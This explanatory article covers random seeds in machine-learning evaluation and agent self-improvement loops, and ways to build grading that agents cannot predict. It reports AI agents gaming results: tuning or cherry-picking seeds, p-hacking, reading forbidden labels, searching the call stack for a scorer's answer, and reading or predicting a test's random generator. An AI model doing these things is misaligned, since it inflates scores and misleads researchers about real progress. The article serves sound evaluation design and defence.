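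A program that knows a test's random seed can regenerate the inputs and prepare the answers in advance. The repaired KernelBench test draws its seeds from a cryptographically unpredictable source. Zhong and colleagues list this among six layers of defence, but do not describe an attack that prompted it.

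## Research agents that keep a lucky seed

Some coding agents run experiments in which they edit a training program, train a small model, check its score, and keep the edit if the score went up. A random seed usually determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so the same program scores a little better or worse with different seeds. An agent that can edit the seed can therefore raise the score without improving the program. Even an agent that never changes the seed can mistake a chance increase in the score for an improvement to the program.

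### The best of many tries

Suppose scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, and an agent tries several changes that have no effect and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the same true average plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 10 scores will be about 1.5σ above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5σ.

Human researchers can do the same thing by hand if they run a program with several seeds and publish the best result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how much this raises scores on 1,965 datasets. The scores are AUC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method is a random forest, which combines many decision trees built with random numbers. The third column below is the bell-curve prediction, with σ set to 0.0104 to match the row for 10 seeds.

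| Seeds tried | Expected best | Predicted gain in AUC | Measured gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1.97σ | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Logistic regression, which produces the same model from every seed, gained nothing. The gain also gets smaller with more data. In a separate experiment, the best of 10 seeds added 0.137 on samples of 50 rows but only 0.005 on samples of 10,000.

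### How a loop turns noise into progress

A keep-if-better loop compares each new score with the best one so far. If no change has any effect, the highest of the first k scores is equally likely to be any of them, so run k sets a new record with probability 1/k. A baseline run followed by 99 useless changes will therefore produce, on average,

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

kept improvements, with a total gain of about 2.5σ. Most of them come early. The log looks like that of a real project whose best ideas came first.

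The lucky record then makes real improvements harder to detect. If it is 2.5σ above the true average, a change that raises that average by 1σ has only a 7% chance of beating the record in a single run.

Remeasuring both the old and new versions each time removes that obstacle but creates another problem. Suppose a change makes the program worse by some amount e, and the measured difference between versions has a standard deviation of e. The loop accepts the change 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured improvement averages about 0.5e. A loop that tries many such changes makes the program steadily worse, even though it logs each accepted change as a gain.

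In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. The noise came from the choice of test questions instead of a training seed, but selecting the highest score inflates the result in both cases. When the loops reused the same 16 questions throughout, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on 600 questions kept out of the search. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

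Loops that started from good instructions had little room to improve. In the first four runs on each of two tasks, loops with 16 questions reported average improvements of 12.5 and 14.1 points, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0 points.

### Seed 137

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a project in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps a change if it lowers the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data.

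Karpathy's repository included a chart of the agent's progress. A Hacker News reader pointed out that the last improvement the agent kept on the chart was "random seed 42 -> 137", so the agent had tuned the seed like any other setting.

Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) said that autoresearch largely rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that tune machine-learning programs automatically. Karpathy replied in the Hacker News thread that his agent can change any part of the code, so "the notion of a 'hyperparameter' dissolves" (a hyperparameter is a setting such as the learning rate). The distinction is fair, but being able to change any part of the code also let the agent change the seed.

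After a later session, Karpathy noted that seed 137 had not helped, and that an earlier gain from a 5% warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training, had not reproduced either. "These things are fragile," he wrote, a remark that adlrocha also quotes in *Auto-research*. The later session began from a different version of the program, and there is no reason to expect a seed that suits one version to suit another. The original gain may still have been repeatable, since running the same code with seed 137 should give much the same loss, but repeating it would not show that the agent had found a better way to train.

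Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, measured how much the seed matters when training a small language model. He had tried several changes to the model. The best improved the loss by 2% and another by only 0.3%, so he trained seven more models to measure the noise. Different initial weights mattered quite a lot, while other randomness during training had little effect.

Agents sometimes run this check themselves. The New Guard, a website, describes an autoresearch run in which about 60 experiments landed within 0.005 of the baseline loss. The agent then ran a seed test on an unchanged configuration.

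The loop also found real improvements. According to adlrocha, changes from autoresearch cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. But a reader can't tell from the log which entries are real improvements and which are lucky seeds.

### Do other research agents select their results?

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues working with Anthropic, describes agents choosing seeds on a harder problem. The researchers had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in a week of tuning older methods.

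The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. The researchers list "iteratively cherry-picking random seeds" among the agents' reward hacks. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same hacks.

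Seed selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. Another successful method used seeds legitimately, training models from 16 seeds and combining their predictions, so it didn't depend on finding a lucky one.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) looks at p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of the same data and reporting the ones that give the desired result. Frontier agents refused to p-hack in one setting and did it in up to 100% of their analyses in another. The paper argues that an agent's own caution isn't guaranteed to prevent p-hacking, and proposes a statistical correction called selective replay.

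*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of the code and model outputs from two research projects found no sign of p-hacking or cherry-picking, although 7 of 11 people expected an agent to do one or the other. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

### Coin flips as training data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a task with nothing to learn. Each example has 50 random numbers and a label set by a fair coin flip. The agent trains on 80% of the examples and tries to raise its accuracy on the other 20%, the public test set. Its instructions follow the autoresearch pattern of keeping an edit that improves the score and undoing one that doesn't. Any lasting public score above 50% has to come from fitting the public labels, which doesn't help on a hidden test set with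 new coin flips.

The smallest version has 20 public test examples. On these, the best of 10 random guessers would score about 67% on average, and the best of 100 would score about 77%. On the largest version's 20,000 test examples, the best of 100 would average only 50.9%.

Two AI judges marked an average of 16.3% of runs on this task as reward hacking. On the benchmark's other two tasks, where agents could look up test answers from related training examples, the figures were 82.5% and 72.5%.

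The judges' rules explain part of the difference. The agent could open the file containing the public labels, although its instructions said that only the scoring program could use them. Agents often read the labels anyway and used them to compare models or search for good combinations. The judges did not count this in itself as reward hacking if the submitted program didn't contain the leak and its accuracy on the hidden set was near chance. An agent could therefore try many candidates, submit a slightly lucky one that didn't contain the leak, and pass.

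The judges also disagreed about how large a gap between public and hidden scores could come from noise. One flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other flagged 21.0%.

The scores suggest that some unflagged runs had also kept lucky results. In 69.4% of the "not reward hacking" judgments on this task, the program did worse on the hidden set than on the public one. Without selection, this should happen at most about half the time. But the median gap was only half a percentage point, compared with 25 points in the flagged runs.

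Prasad and colleagues first tried the original autoresearch project with five agents and saw no clear cheating, even when they put the agents under pressure. On BaitBench, an explicit rule against shortcuts lowered the overall rate of reward hacking only from 60% to 54%, so instructions alone are a weak defence.

### Fixing the seed

Putting the seed in a file that the agent cannot edit would have prevented the change from 42 to 137. But other edits would still produce new random errors, because a different layer size or batch size changes how the program uses its random numbers, and even a tiny change in the arithmetic can change the rest of the training run. The best of 100 edits can therefore still look 2.5σ better than it is.

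An agent could also change the initial weights without changing the seed. Drawing one extra random number before the program creates the weights would shift all the numbers that follow, much as a player's moves do in Pokémon Red.

A fixed seed can still make comparisons fairer, as in Ng and Jordan's method, because two versions that start with identical weights have some of the same luck. But the winning version may work better with those starting weights than with others.

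### Repeating each experiment

Averaging over m independent seeds divides the noise by √m. With a budget of 100 runs, an agent can test many changes once or fewer changes several times:

| Changes tested | Seeds per change | Apparent gain of the best useless change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.51σ |
| 25 | 4 | 0.98σ |
| 10 | 10 | 0.49σ |

Testing each change on more seeds makes the result more reliable, but the agent can test fewer ideas. If the loop uses the same ten seeds for every change, it can also overfit to them, just as an agent can memorise a fixed set of levels.

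Running two more seeds can overturn a finding. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports on a model trained on its own majority-vote answers and tested on 175 problems. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. With the second seed it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third it gained 18 and lost 24.

Repeated runs help only if the agent reports all of them. The grading rubric of *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, checks whether agents reported every random seed or only the favourable ones.

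### Confirming on new seeds

It takes less compute to search with one seed per change and repeat only the winner, using seeds drawn after the agent has chosen it. The choice cannot depend on those seeds, so the average over them is free of selection bias. The original program needs new runs too, since its first score may have been unusually low. With eight new seeds for each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5σ. A real gain of 1σ would be two standard errors, so 16 extra runs after a search of 100 are barely enough to distinguish it from noise.

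In rough outline, the research agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs an unchanged baseline on several seeds to measure the noise. During the search, it tests most changes quickly on one seed. The agent then reruns its best result on other seeds and reports their average instead of the original score. The result counts as an improvement only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin and meets the task's constraints on every seed.

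Testing changes on new seeds is less reliable if the agent can keep submitting changes until one passes. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing, an agent that submits 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Whoever runs the test has to count the attempts and keep the new seeds out of the agent's reach until it has committed to a change.

Confirmation makes the reported gain more accurate, but it may not lead to a better program. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also scored better on the other half. Final accuracy was no higher than when they simply kept any rewrite that scored better, possibly because the loop reused both halves in every round. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.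 This test used about a tenth of the search's evaluation budget.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) found a similar pattern with a stricter acceptance rule called REUSE. Over 30 runs, the average real improvement was 7.02 points with REUSE and 7.04 with a rule that took the best-scoring candidate. In three of those runs, the best-score rule accepted 35 changes, of which 6 were false improvements, while REUSE accepted 10, none of them false. A rule based on the Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, was too strict and averaged only 2.35 points.

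When hundreds of experiments have reused a validation set, confirmation runs need new test data as well as new seeds. The reused set gradually becomes training data, as held-out levels do when developers keep testing on them, and new seeds don't correct for that.

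## Seed hygiene

New seeds help only if the program uses them and the agent can't access them. Ordinary programming mistakes can break either condition. Several copies of an environment may run on one seed, a reset may restore an old seed, or the agent and the environment may draw from the same generator. These mistakes rarely cause an error message, so a training run can finish normally with far less randomness than its designers intended.

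### Parallel copies with one seed

Training programs usually run many copies of an environment at once to collect experience faster. In a forum thread, *Seed of envs while using multi works/vector envs*, a user of the reinforcement-learning library RLlib described ten worker processes with ten copies each, where all 100 copies had the same seed.

If 100 copies of an environment start from the same seed and the agent chooses the same actions in each, all 100 play the same episode. After 1,000 steps each, they have produced 100,000 steps, of which 99,000 are duplicates. The duplicates also make averages less reliable than they look, because the average of 100 identical scores is as noisy as a single score. If the agent picks its actions at random, the episodes diverge, but they all still start in the same level.

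The reply in the thread suggested that each worker add its own number to the seed. If there are ten workers and all ten copies in each use that worker's seed, there are only ten different seeds, and 90% of the steps can still be duplicates. According to *Vectorized Environments*, Stable-Baselines3, another popular library, gives every copy its own seed by counting up from the given one.

Giving each copy the next seed in sequence works within a single run, but NumPy's *Parallel random number generation* marks the method as unsafe because people tend to repeat an experiment with the starting seed raised by one. A run of 100 copies that starts from seed 42 uses seeds 42 to 141. A second run that starts from seed 43 uses seeds 43 to 142, so it shares 99 seeds with the first, and the two runs are poor evidence that a result holds up.

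Seeds overlap much more when a program adds both the copy number and the episode number to a base seed. An example in Gymnasium's *Gym Migration Guide* seeds each episode with 42 plus the episode number, which is fine for one environment. If a program runs several copies of the environment and also adds the copy number, copy 1's fifth episode has the same seed as copy 0's sixth. With 100 copies and 1,000 episodes each, 100,000 episodes share only 1,099 seeds.

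NumPy's remedy is for the program to pass the copy number and the root seed as separate items in a list. NumPy then hashes the list, scrambling the numbers so thoroughly that changing one input bit gives each output bit about a 50% chance of flipping. The `spawn` function does this bookkeeping automatically and creates as many child generators as the program needs. For n children, the chance that any two coincide is at most about n²/2¹²⁸, which is about 3 in 10²⁷ for a million children.

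The fault is easy to find by resetting all the copies and comparing their first observations. If the level generator is good, 100 copies should show about 100 different levels.

### The repeated augmentations in PyTorch

The best-known case of duplicated randomness comes from ordinary image training. Programs often crop or flip each picture at random, which is called augmentation, to give the network more variety. PyTorch can prepare the pictures in several worker processes. On many systems, each worker started as a copy of the main process, including the state of NumPy's global random number generator, so all the workers made the same "random" choices.

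With four workers, at most a quarter of the random choices were distinct. If the program started new workers for each pass through the data, and the main process drew no NumPy numbers in between, the next pass used the same numbers again. After ten passes, only 2.5% of the choices would be distinct. The pictures still differed, so training worked, but with less variety than the programmer expected.

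*The Quest for PRNG*, a blog post, reports that Tanel Pärnamaa analysed thousands of public projects and claimed that, in the vast majority of those with custom datasets, data-loading workers repeated the same NumPy random numbers. Karpathy commented in 2021 that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse". Hardly anyone wants four workers to make identical crops, and PyTorch changed its default. The post nevertheless argues that the behaviour is a feature, and NumPy was doing what it had always done.

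According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker*, each worker now seeds the Python, PyTorch and NumPy random number generators. The developers had considered giving NumPy the same seed as Python's `random` module, but both use the same algorithm and would then go through the same sequence of states, according to the commit message *Add generate_state for NumPy seeding*. NumPy's seed is therefore a hash of a base seed and the worker number. The other two generators still use the base seed plus the worker number, but because the base seed comes from the main process's generator, runs are much less likely to overlap than when a person picks consecutive base seeds such as 42 and 43.

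### Resets that restore the seed

A single environment can also repeat itself over time, as in the coin-flip game, if a program passes the same seed at every reset.

One answer in the Stack Overflow thread *How should OpenAI environments (gyms) use env.seed(0)?* tells readers to seed the environment "EVERY time" they reset it. This is harmless if the seed changes each time, but reusing the constant seed from the question makes every episode start the same way.

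Gym originally set the seed through a separate function, `env.seed()`. Version 0.26 removed it and made the seed an optional argument to the reset, and Gymnasium kept the change. Gymnasium's *v0.26.0 Release Notes* give two reasons. People almost always called the function at the start of an episode, and some environments, such as Atari, rely on external generators that accept a seed only at a reset. In those environments, calling `env.seed()` mid-episode could have no effect until the next reset.

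The new interface makes clear when seeding happens, but it makes it easy to write `reset(seed=42)` inside a loop. Gymnasium's *Env* page advises passing a seed once, right after creating the environment, "and then never again". Later resets without a seed don't restart the random number generator, so each episode is different, but the whole series can still be reproduced from the original seed.

The commercial games Pokémon Scarlet and Violet appear to have shipped with the same kind of fault. In November 2022, players noticed that online battles kept opening with the same random outcomes. Automaton's *Pokémon Scarlet and Violet seem to use the same RNG seed* describes a player who opened with a move that should hit 90% of the time and missed all 14 times, which has odds of one in 100 trillion. The outlet then ran dozens of battles and found the same pattern.

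Automaton also tested Metronome, a move that triggers another move at random. As an opening move, Metronome always produced Happy Hour if the opponent had chosen a status move, and Spit Up if the opponent had chosen an attack. The two kinds of move probably use different numbers of random draws before Metronome's turn. Players could exploit the pattern with one-hit knockout moves, which normally hit about 30% of the time but always hit when the second Pokémon on a side used them. Automaton saw this only in the Casual Battles mode and not in battles against friends, so the fault was probably in how that mode set its seed.

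Nobody could have noticed from a single battle that the random events were repeating. Playing the same opening moves in several episodes shows whether the events differ.

### One generator for agent and environment

Python and NumPy each have a global random number generator that any code in the program can use. If the agent and the environment share it, every number the agent draws changes what happens next in the environment. In the coin-flip game, the register produces the flips 1111000100. If the agent draws one number from the same register before the game starts, the flips become 1110001001.

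Many agents draw one random number to decide whether to explore and, if they do, a second to choose the action. When the agent and environment share a random number generator, this extra draw changes the environment's later random events. Two agents that start from the same seed soon face different events, so comparing them is no longer fair. Code that can draw extra numbers at will could even steer the environment without making a move in the game. A typical neural-network policy can't do this, because the surrounding program decides how many numbers to draw.

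The environment can also interfere with the agent's exploration. If it reseeds the global generator with the same seed at each reset, the agent's random moves are the same in every episode, and the entire episode repeats until training changes the policy. In the Stack Overflow thread, Dennis Soemers suggested creating a dedicated generator for the environment and leaving the global one alone. Gymnasium now gives each environment its own generator for events and seeds random action sampling separately.

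The separate generators need different seeds. In the documentation for its Gymnasium-based optimisation software, CERN warns users not to reseed several generators with the same seed. Suppose the coin-flip environment and a randomly guessing agent have separate generators of the same type, both with seed 0101. The agent's guesses match every flip, and it scores 10 out of 10 without learning anything.

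In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) split the randomness further by giving no-ops, exploration, sticky actions and the choice of training examples separate seeded generators. They could then vary one source while holding the rest fixed. On Breakout, they found that a single source could change an agent's performance substantially.

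You can detect a random number generator shared by the agent and the environment by running the environment twice with the same seed and the same fixed actions, and drawing one extra random number on the agent's side in the second run. If the generators are separate, the environment should behave the same way in both runs.

### Agent code that can reach the generator

Separate random number generators prevent accidental interference, but they don't stop code from deliberately accessing the test's generator. A program written by a coding agent may run in the same process as the test, and Python lets code inspect most objects in its process. In Gymnasium, the generator and its seed are ordinary attributes of the environment. The program could read the seed, run a copy of the generator ahead to preview the next inputs, or reset the original generator to a known state.

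*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR report of a model that searched the call stack for an answer the scorer had already calculated. A random number generator in the same process is no better protected than that answer was.

Moving the generator elsewhere isn't enough if the program can guess the seed. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi point out in *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) that where security matters, the seed has to be secret and come from a large range. In popular machine-learning frameworks, they found seeds set from a fixed string or from the system time. A seed set from the time in seconds has only 86,400 possible values per day. At a million guesses a second, trying every 32-bit seed takes 72 minutes, while trying every 128-bit seed would take about 10²⁵ years.

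*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) describes attacks that recovered 32-bit seeds from image generators, and recommends a cryptographic random number generator with a 256-bit seed. Such a generator took about eight times as long to produce the noise, but this step had previously taken at most 0.037% of the total time. The slowdown could matter more in a fast simulator that draws random numbers at every step.

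Houlamy and colleagues built the SplitBench grading system on the assumption that the agent's code will take over whatever environment it runs in. The agent works in one container. After it stops, the system copies its files into a fresh container for each test case. A separate trusted program generates any random inputs from a secret seed that the operator chooses for each run, and sends them to the container. It then compares the outputs with answers that never leave the trusted side. Because the seed is secret, the grading code can be public.

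To test SplitBench, researchers converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to the system, then let adversarial agents read the grading code. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attacks. Most of the others exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. The attacks covered many kinds of tampering, so the result doesn't measure how much the secret seed contributed.

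A process the agent started earlier may still be running when the test begins. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build AI tools for biology, ends all of the agent's processes before scoring and keeps the test data in a separate container.

### A seeding scheme

The following scheme avoids the faults above. "Hash" means a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and the supervisor is a process whose memory and files the agent's code cannot access.

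```
SUPERVISOR, before training
  root = 128 random bits from the operating system
  for each environment copy i:
      env_seed[i] = hash(root, "environment", i)
  agent_seed = hash(root, "agent")
  pass on env_seed and agent_seed, but not root

TRAINING
  for each environment copy i:
      env[i].rng = generator(env_seed[i])
  agent.rng = generator(agent_seed)
  for each episode:
      reset env[i] without a seed

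SUPERVISOR, when the agent is final
  stop all of the agent's processes
  late = 128 new random bits from the operating system
  for each test episode j:
      test_seed[j] = hash(root, late, "test", j)
  run each test in a fresh process, scored from outside
  record root, late, software versions, actions and scores
```

The names in the hash keep the random streams separate, and a project can add more names, such as "sticky actions". A cryptographic hash can't practically be reversed, so the root seed can't be recovered from the agent's seed. NumPy's `spawn` is suitable for training but not for hiding the root seed, because each child object carries the original seed. The bits drawn late protect the test even if the root seed has leaked.

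If the agent writes code, the training environments should run in their own processes too. Otherwise the agent can still read `env_seed` and learn to win with advance knowledge that will be useless in the test.

### Repeatable without being predictable

Fixed seeds are useful to researchers, but an agent can exploit a seed that it can learn in advance. A fixed seed lets a developer replay the same episode when chasing a bug, and it makes it easier to tell whether a change in the score came from the agent. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair visual software, fixes inputs such as game seeds for this reason.

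Keeping a seed secret conflicts with making the test reproducible only while the agent can still act on the seed. The operator can keep the test seed secret until the last test is over, then publish it with the results. Anyone can then rerun the test, and the agent had no chance to prepare for it. Once published, the seed is still useful for debugging but no longer suitable for scoring.

If the seed is secret, an operator could try several and report the result from a lucky one, as some research agents do. The operator can rule this out by publishing a hash of the seed before running the tests. If the seed has 128 random bits, the hash doesn't reveal it, and the operator can later use the hash to prove that the seed wasn't swapped. With a 32-bit seed, the agent could hash all 4.3 billion values and find the match.

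Recording the seed may not be enough to repeat a run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone and web apps. When they set the documented seed once at the start, 42 replays matched the original outputs, database changes and verdicts. When they reset the random number generator to that seed before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from login tokens in the printed text. When they compared only database changes and verdicts, 66 replays matched with the seed set once and 70 with it reset each time.

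The frequent resets could make the app repeat login tokens. In one run with 20 logins, it issued the same token every time, as it had in the original run, instead of 20 different ones. When Liu and Lu added a logout at the end, the logout also blocked the token from the first login, and an attempt to create a playlist failed. They therefore don't recommend frequent resets as a general method. A safer record includes the generator's full state at each saved point, because a seed doesn't record how many numbers the program has already drawn.

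Parallel simulators also need a way to replay a recording from one world without running the others. ManiSkill, a robot simulator, can run many worlds at once on a graphics processor, and its guide *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* explains that one seed often decides the randomisation in all of them. The guide's remedy is to give each world its own random number generator. This is slower than drawing all the numbers together, so ManiSkill recommends it at least for choosing objects and textures, which happens rarely. Users can restore saved positions and speeds directly.

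Hardware differences can also prevent exact replication. Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same fully seeded program on two machines and got different learning curves, because processors can differ in how they round and order calculations. Others can use the recorded actions and scores to check a result even when they can't reproduce every number.

### What seeding cannot fix

Good seeding removes duplicate worlds, repeated episodes and test inputs that an agent can know in advance, but it can't add randomness to a game that has almost none. In the ALE without sticky actions, 100 secret seeds may produce 100 identical episodes. Nagarajan and colleagues had this problem when testing agents that always took their highest-rated action. They began each test episode with a different prepared sequence of several dozen moves, giving the agent 100 different starting positions.

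An agent may still be able to influence the generator's output during an episode, as in Pokémon Red. A designer can weaken the link between moves and random numbers with a counter-based generator such as Philox, which NumPy includes. Philox produces each number by encrypting a counter with a secret key. If the game uses the frame number as the counter and a separate key for each type of event, an extra draw in one place no longer changes the numbers drawn elsewhere. The agent can still wait for a better frame, but it needs the key to tell which frame that is. Periodic reseeding, as on the NetHack server, limits the damage if an agent works out the generator's state.

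A new seed draws new numbers from the same distribution. Even a secret seed would therefore not have exposed the flaw in GPT-5.5's ReLU program, which failed only on negative inputs.

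## What predictable environments do to evaluation scores

An evaluation usually reports an average score over many episodes with an error bar, typically the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of episodes. This formula assumes that the episodes are independent, but in a predictable environment many of them may be copies of one another.

### How many episodes count

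Suppose an agent always takes its highest-rated action and plays a deterministic game 100 times from the same start. It scores 820 every time, so s is zero and the reported result is 820 ± 0. But the last 99 episodes only repeat the first, so the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent episodes that would give the same precision, is 1. If scores from other starts would vary with a standard deviation of 200, the 820 could easily be 200 points away from the agent's average. A hundred independent episodes would have reduced the error to about 20.

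Random starts raise the effective sample size, but only up to the number of different starts. Take the 31 starts that 0 to 30 no-ops produce, and let σ be the standard deviation of the agent's scores across starting situations in general. After n episodes from k starts, the standard error for those situations is

σ √( 1/k + (k − 1)/(kn) ).

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first never does.

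| Episodes | Different starts, on average | Usual error bar | Standard error for new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.32σ | 0.36σ |
| 100 | 29.8 | 0.10σ | 0.20σ |
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.03σ | 0.18σ |

With 1,000 episodes, the usual error bar is nearly six times too small. Even 0.18σ is probably too small, because the 31 starts are successive frames of the same idle opening and are likely to be similar. If only the average over those 31 starts matters, a deterministic agent can play each one once, and the result has no sampling error.

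If the agent picks its actions at random, repeating a level does add information, but only about how those random choices affect the score. Suppose scores vary as much between levels as between attempts at the same level. Playing five levels 200 times each then gives about ten times the error of playing 1,000 levels once each, although both tests have 1,000 episodes.

Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured this kind of variation in Atari games without sticky actions. They trained three types of agent ten times each on five games, then had every trained agent play 100 games. In Breakout, PPO averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of 3.2, although its scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. In Q\*bert, A2C's scores had two peaks, and few games ended near its average of 2,425, which lay between them. Clary and colleagues therefore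 recommend publishing the distribution of scores.

A small standard error must also apply to the quantity being estimated. A thousand games played by ten trained agents can give a precise estimate of how well those ten agents play, but they include only ten samples of what the training method produces.

### Scores under different rules

Scores measured with no-ops, human starts and sticky actions are averages over different sets of episodes. No conversion factor can turn one into another, because each rule's effect depends on the agent.

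How often an evaluation disturbs an agent's routine can also change the ranking. Suppose agent A scores 1,000 if nothing disturbs its routine and 100 otherwise, while agent B always scores 600. If a rule disturbs a fraction d of the episodes, A averages 1,000 − 900d, so it beats B only if the rule disturbs fewer than about 44% of episodes.

In the 2017 test by Machado and colleagues, the Brute came first in deterministic Space Invaders, Sarsa second and DQN third. Adding sticky actions reversed the order. Sarsa's lead over DQN in the deterministic game was small enough to be chance, but the Brute's fall was too large to be.

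Tests can also differ in less visible ways. Early Atari studies trained every agent for the same number of episodes, but Machado and colleagues point out that good players often survive longer, so agents that improved early also got more training.

The rules on memory matter just as much for language models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the controls and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as

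(human actions / agent's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. The human figure comes from people playing the game for the first time. The foundation has published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" ones and keeps another 55 for its competition.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official test software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize later tested a newer model under two similar rules.

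| Model | Games | What the model could keep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning, with summaries of older material | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | Notes it chose to carry forward | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | Reasoning, with summaries of older material | 98.6% |

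The ranking of GPT-6 Astra's effort settings also changed. Maximum effort scored highest with notes alone, but the "high" setting scored highest, at 99.9%, when the model kept its reasoning. A 1.3-point difference so close to 100% may be chance.

Headlines can also compare scores from different sets of games. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%. OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, which are easier. The Opus figure probably comes from the semi-private games, because the article describes it as four times the previous record, which was 7.8% on those games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told the outlet that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". He finds this acceptable if all customers can use the settings and the report clearly states both the settings and the cost.

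### Testing whether an agent reacts or remembers

Several simple tests help to find out where a high score came from. Each can mislead, so it is best to run them together.

The replay test blindly repeats the recorded actions of a successful episode. If the replay succeeds, the environment is repeatable, at least for that start. The agent may still not have memorised anything, because the recorded actions of an agent that memorised nothing would work just as well. If the replay fails, something varied, but it may only have been a fault in the recording, such as an action logged one frame late. A single successful replay can also be luck, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

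If the same actions still score well when replayed on new seeds, the task hardly requires the agent to react, as with the walking robots that followed a fixed rhythm.

ARC-AGI-3 games are designed to play out the same way when the same moves are repeated. The ARC Prize Foundation replays recordings to check that its software reproduces them faithfully, and it has released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by repeating human moves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* makes 342 step-by-step human recordings of these games publicly available. The foundation therefore never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

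A tester can check whether the agent uses what it sees by blanking the observations, for example with a black screen. An agent that keeps its score is playing open-loop. A drop in score is harder to interpret. A network with no internal memory may need the picture to track its place in a memorised list of actions, so its score can drop even though it is replaying that list. A competent agent's score may also drop because it never saw a black screen in training. Showing pictures from a different episode avoids the second problem, since they look normal but don't match the current game.

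A short delay at an unpredictable moment throws off the timing of a memorised list of actions. The tester can run the agent from the same start with and without the delay and compare the two scores. An agent that reacts to what is happening in the game should recover, unless the delay would hurt any player, as it does when a ball is about to pass the paddle. Giving a human or a known reactive agent the same delay shows how much loss to expect. In turn-based games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, nothing happens while the player waits, so the tester has to insert a harmless extra move instead.

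Changing the seed reveals whether the agent has memorised particular levels or random events. The tester should first check that the seed affects the environment, since an Atari game without sticky actions may run identically under 100 seeds. A lower score on new seeds can also mean that the new levels are harder, so the tester should run a simple baseline agent on both sets to compare their difficulty. An agent can still score well on new seeds by using a shortcut that works under all of them, such as heading for the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, where the coin always is.

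The typical results differ by agent:

| Agent and environment | Replay | Wrong or blank picture | Short delay | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, deterministic game | Succeeds | Usually no change | Large drop | Large drop if the seed matters |
| Memorised levels, deterministic game | Succeeds | Large drop | Often a small drop | Large drop |
| General skill, deterministic game | Succeeds | Large drop | Small drop | Little change |
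| General skill, fresh randomness | Usually fails | Large drop | Small drop | Little change |

Only the new seed clearly separates the second row from the third.

### A baseline that maps the game

The remaining test is to score a program that exploits repetition. For Atari, this could be the Brute. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a suitable program for the preview version of ARC-AGI-3, which had six games and 52 levels.

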